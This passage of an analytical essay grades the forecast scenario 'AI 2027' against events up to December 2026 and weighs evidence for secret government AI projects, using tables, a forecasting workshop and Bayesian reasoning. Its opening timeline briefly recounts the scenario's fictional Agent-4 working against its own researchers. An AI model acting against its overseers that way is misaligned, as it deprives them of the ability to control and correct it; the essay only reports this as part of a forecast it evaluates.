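- **May:** The president has seen an early version of Agent-3, but most officials, academics and journalists still underestimate the pace of progress. British government testers know nothing, because OpenBrain promised them access before "deployment" and defined that word as external release.
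- **July:** OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a weaker, cheaper version of Agent-3.
- **September:** Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them and circulate a memo.
- **October:** A whistleblower gives the memo to The New York Times, and the public hears of Agent-4 for the first time. Congress issues subpoenas, and allied governments discover that they had been shown obsolete models.

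The scenario's early disclosure is probably more realistic than Grimes's formula from the section on leaks suggests. With 250 insiders and his highest leak rate, the formula gives about a 4% chance of exposure between January and October. But Grimes took his rates from old government scandals, and in 2026 more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to one news site.

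### The record up to December 2026

None of those events was due by December 2026. Eight items in the earlier part of the scenario relate to secrecy, and the table compares them with what is publicly known.

| Date in scenario | Item | Public record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | An internal model is "great" at helping with AI research | Companies do use internal models for research, but "great" has no threshold | Too vague |
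| Late 2025 | The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | The authors later put the lead at 0–2 months | Miss |
| Late 2025 | The leader's newest public model took 10²⁷ operations to train | Most companies do not disclose this | Cannot be checked |
| Early 2026 | AI makes the leader's algorithmic progress 50% faster | Companies hold the data, and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's study | Cannot be checked |
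| Early 2026 | The leader releases a model after using it internally | Major models spend months inside a company before release | Match |
| Early 2026 | The leader's security is at the second of RAND's five levels | Google described its security for one 2025 model this way | Partial match |
| Mid-2026 | China starts merging its AI research around a huge site at the Tianwan nuclear plant | No public report of a merger or of such a site | Miss, on public evidence |
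| Late 2026 | The Defense Department quietly starts contracting directly with the leader | It announced a contract with OpenAI in June 2025 | Match, but early and public |

The scenario's matches with real events are not very impressive. Companies were already using models internally before release when the authors wrote it, and RAND's public security levels described weaknesses that many people had noticed. The Pentagon contract is more curious, because a footnote to the scenario specifies an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible type of government contract, and the real contract took that form. But the authors had written that they were not at all confident in this detail and chose it to be concrete. The Pentagon also commonly uses these agreements to buy new technology, so nobody needed inside information to guess it.

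Outsiders can't check two of the forecast's items, though both are quite precise, because the companies keep the relevant numbers private. This is ordinary confidentiality, and it doesn't make the forecast right or wrong.

Some of what the scenario places in 2027 happened early. In 2026 companies withheld strong models and briefed the government about them, and worried employees talked to reporters. In the scenario a whistleblower reveals Agent-4, but the public mostly learned of the real models from the companies themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic announced several of their unreleased models.

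In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that most of its qualitative predictions for 2025 were on pace, while measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. They had expected a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability, but the best model reached 74.5%. A reader pointed out that they had not directly graded the gap between internal and public models, which he thought was much smaller than the scenario implied.

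The result also depends on which version of the forecast is used. The length of coding task that models could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by one version, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in a graph that the forecasters had published with an error in it. They disclosed the error themselves and released a spreadsheet so that others could check their scores.

If everything in the scenario happened at 65% of the predicted speed, the October 2027 leak would move to about February 2029. Adjusting the dates this way is reasonable when the speed is based on other, measurable items, but it becomes an excuse if the scenario's supporters do it again each time an event fails to occur.

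### A forecast of a government-led project

Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project relied largely on their own judgement about what the government would do. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, used a more structured method. Its organisers told participants to assume that the first AI system able to speed up leading teams' research on algorithms tenfold would be developed in the United States by the end of 2035, and asked them who would develop it.

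A project counted as led by the US government only if the government decided whether and when to start or stop developing the model, acquired the finished model, and was free to use it.

The organisers invited 26 people, of whom 11 took part: six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. The organisers used the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). In a three-hour online workshop, participants made private estimates, saw one another's figures and reasons, looked at historical data, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. Unlike some similar methods, the protocol does not push the group towards a consensus.

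The average of the participants' median estimates was 34%. Forecasters averaged 28% and policy experts 40%. The 34% divides into five kinds of project:

| Form of government-led project | Average probability |
|---|---|
| A consortium of several laboratories | 14% |
| A contract with one private company | 9% |
| A government laboratory | 4% |
| A company nationalised partway through | 4% |
| A company legally compelled to do the work | 3% |

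The forecasts were very uncertain, with an average 90% interval of 11% to 61%, and discussion barely changed anyone's mind. The historical data did not settle much either. Among 35 past American innovations, the government had led 78% of the very expensive projects but only 23% of the notable AI developments. Weighting all the categories equally gave 59%. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave 13% for a similar question. The estimate therefore depends at least as much on the choice of comparison as on the arithmetic, and averaging eleven people's opinions does not remove that problem.

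Even if the 34% figure were precise, it would be the probability of a government-led project, which could be public because neither condition in the definition mentions secrecy. Congress paid openly for the Apollo programme and could do the same for an AI consortium. A covert project also need not involve the government. Tegmark's fictional Omega Team is entirely covert and has no connection to it. Participants gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control the project if the government led it. That comes to about 16% overall, but the public knows about many military and intelligence programmes, so even a project under their control might not be covert.

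The definition also leaves out a good deal of secret government involvement. In the study's example, the White House receives daily reports on a company's training run and can stop it, but the project does not count if the company keeps control of the finished model. The NSA's reviews of unreleased models in 2026 would not count either, however little the public knows about them. The question was also about who would get there first by 2035, so the answer does not estimate whether a project exists now.

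### Calls for a "Manhattan Project"

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines how such a project could work. The Harris brothers run Gladstone AI, which advises on AI and national security. They interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year, including intelligence officers and staff at the leading laboratories.

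In these documents, "Manhattan Project" refers to a proposed project, though readers sometimes treat the phrase as an admission that one already exists. The commission was asking lawmakers to create one, and Harris and Harris write about what should happen "if we end up launching a national project". They also complain that the government knows too little about what the laboratories are doing. Some of their interviewees might have been less worried about this if the government had been running its own frontier project in early 2025. That is only slight evidence against such a project, since most of them would not have known about a well-hidden one.

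The Gladstone report has rows of asterisks where its authors removed text, and according to a note on the cover, they randomised the length of each gap. One gap occurs in a passage about what a future project should be able to do to America's rivals. They could have good reason to withhold such ideas whether or not anyone was carrying them out.

Public advocacy makes a future project somewhat more likely, because officials read it and some may agree. But advocates would publish much the same proposals if no project existed or if one existed without their knowledge.

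### Four ways a story can match events

The most common explanation for an accurate prediction is shared public knowledge. Cartmill and the Manhattan Project's physicists started from the same published discoveries. *AI 2027* bases its forecasts up to 2026 largely on existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. When a forecast based on a trend comes true, it shows that the trend continued. One way to check whether public knowledge explains a prediction is to ask whether other people reading the same material at the time would have made it too.

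A writer may also have inside experience. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, had worked on scenario planning as a governance researcher at OpenAI, according to AI Futures Project's *About Us*. He had written a well-regarded forecast in 2021, before OpenAI hired him. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he could not speculate as freely in public while he worked there. A writer can use such experience to describe how laboratory leaders make decisions without giving away any particular secret. A leak would be a better explanation if a story contained several correct details that were unpublished, hard to guess and unnecessary to the plot.

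Stories can influence the events they describe. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* notes that JD Vance, the US vice president, has said in an interview that he read *AI 2027*. Its authors have run more than 30 role-playing exercises based on it, with participants who included congressional staff and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026, by which time the project had also published its plan for slowing AI down. If officials now tighten security at a laboratory in the way the scenario describes, they may have got the idea from it. The workshop's organisers had a related worry, that overconfident talk of an American government project could lead other countries to start their own.

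The remaining explanation is chance, which matters more when there are many stories. Suppose writers publish 100 detailed scenarios, and each has a 3% chance (an invented figure) of closely matching events by luck. The probability that at least one will match is 95%. Readers will remember that one and forget most of the others. The same thing happens within a single scenario if people quote its successes and not its failures. Forecasters at FutureSearch had provided estimates for *AI 2027* but found its story far-fetched in 2025. A year later, they wrote that many of its specific predictions seemed close to reality. Their change of mind deserves some weight because they had expected slower progress. It would deserve more if it came with a count of all the predictions, including the ones that failed.

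These explanations often work together. A story could be evidence about a hidden fact only if it drew on inside experience, and even then a reader would learn more by questioning the insider than by studying the story.

### Why silence cannot confirm a secret

A forecast of a secret project can seem to succeed when nothing happens. If someone predicts that the government will build a hidden AI and no news of one appears, a supporter may say that the lack of news is exactly what was predicted.

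A lack of news is weak evidence against a hidden project if the project would probably have stayed out of the news. Suppose there is a 10% probability that a particular project exists, and a 95% probability that it would stay out of the news for a year if it did. If it does not exist, no true report of it can appear, so the probability of silence is 100%. The likelihood ratio is 0.95, and a silent year lowers the probability that the project exists from 10% to about 9.5%. False rumours have little effect on this result if they are equally likely whether or not the project exists.

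Silence about a well-hidden project is very weak evidence that the project doesn't exist. It is stronger evidence when the forecast includes a leak. If the forecaster had given a 60% chance that the project would be exposed by a certain date, silence up to that date would have a likelihood ratio of 0.4 and would lower the probability that the project exists from 10% to about 4%. A supporter of the forecast who would have treated a leak as proof must accept this reduction when there isn't one, which the analysts mistakenly refused to do over Iraq.

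The scenario places about two million H100-equivalents (H100e) at Tianwan, China, by early 2027, roughly 25 times as much compute as outside analysts found at Huawei's Horinger campus. Satellite images could show construction on that scale, even though public coverage of China is patchy, but none has been reported. The simplest reading is that this part of the forecast has not come true, and it would be wrong to treat the lack of reports as a sign of excellent security.

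### Signs named in advance

The best argument for writing scenarios is that they can get people to commit to observable signs before anyone knows the answer. After a suspicious event, people can make almost any detail fit a story of concealment. A dated list made beforehand limits this and shows which expected signs never appeared. One independent writer keeps such a list for *AI 2027*. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* describes a separate page for each prediction, with the evidence for and against it and what would change its status. One of the six statuses is "not yet testable", which stops a prediction about 2027 from counting as a success in 2026.

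Some of the signs in *AI 2027* are useful because outsiders can check them in public documents. One is a narrow definition of "deployment", which keeps the British testers in the scenario uninformed. California's SB 53, signed five months after the scenario came out, defines deployment just as narrowly, although it has separate rules for internal use. Anyone reading a company's agreement with a government tester can check whether its definition of "deployment" covers internal use.

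Other signs are easy to observe but have too many innocent causes. In the scenario, laboratory staff need security clearances, and the company sidelines or dismisses people who care about safety. The clearances that the NSA is considering and OpenAI's reported dismissal of three safety researchers resemble these signs, but either could occur without a hidden project.

Scenario writers could make their lists of signs more useful by estimating how often each sign would appear if nobody were hiding anything. Harris and Harris argue that a national project would need a new, fully secure data centre drawing about a gigawatt. Several companies are building sites that large, so size alone would be weak evidence of a secret project. A site that large with military guards, no announced owner and no known customer would be much rarer, and people studying satellite images and permits could start looking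 for one now.
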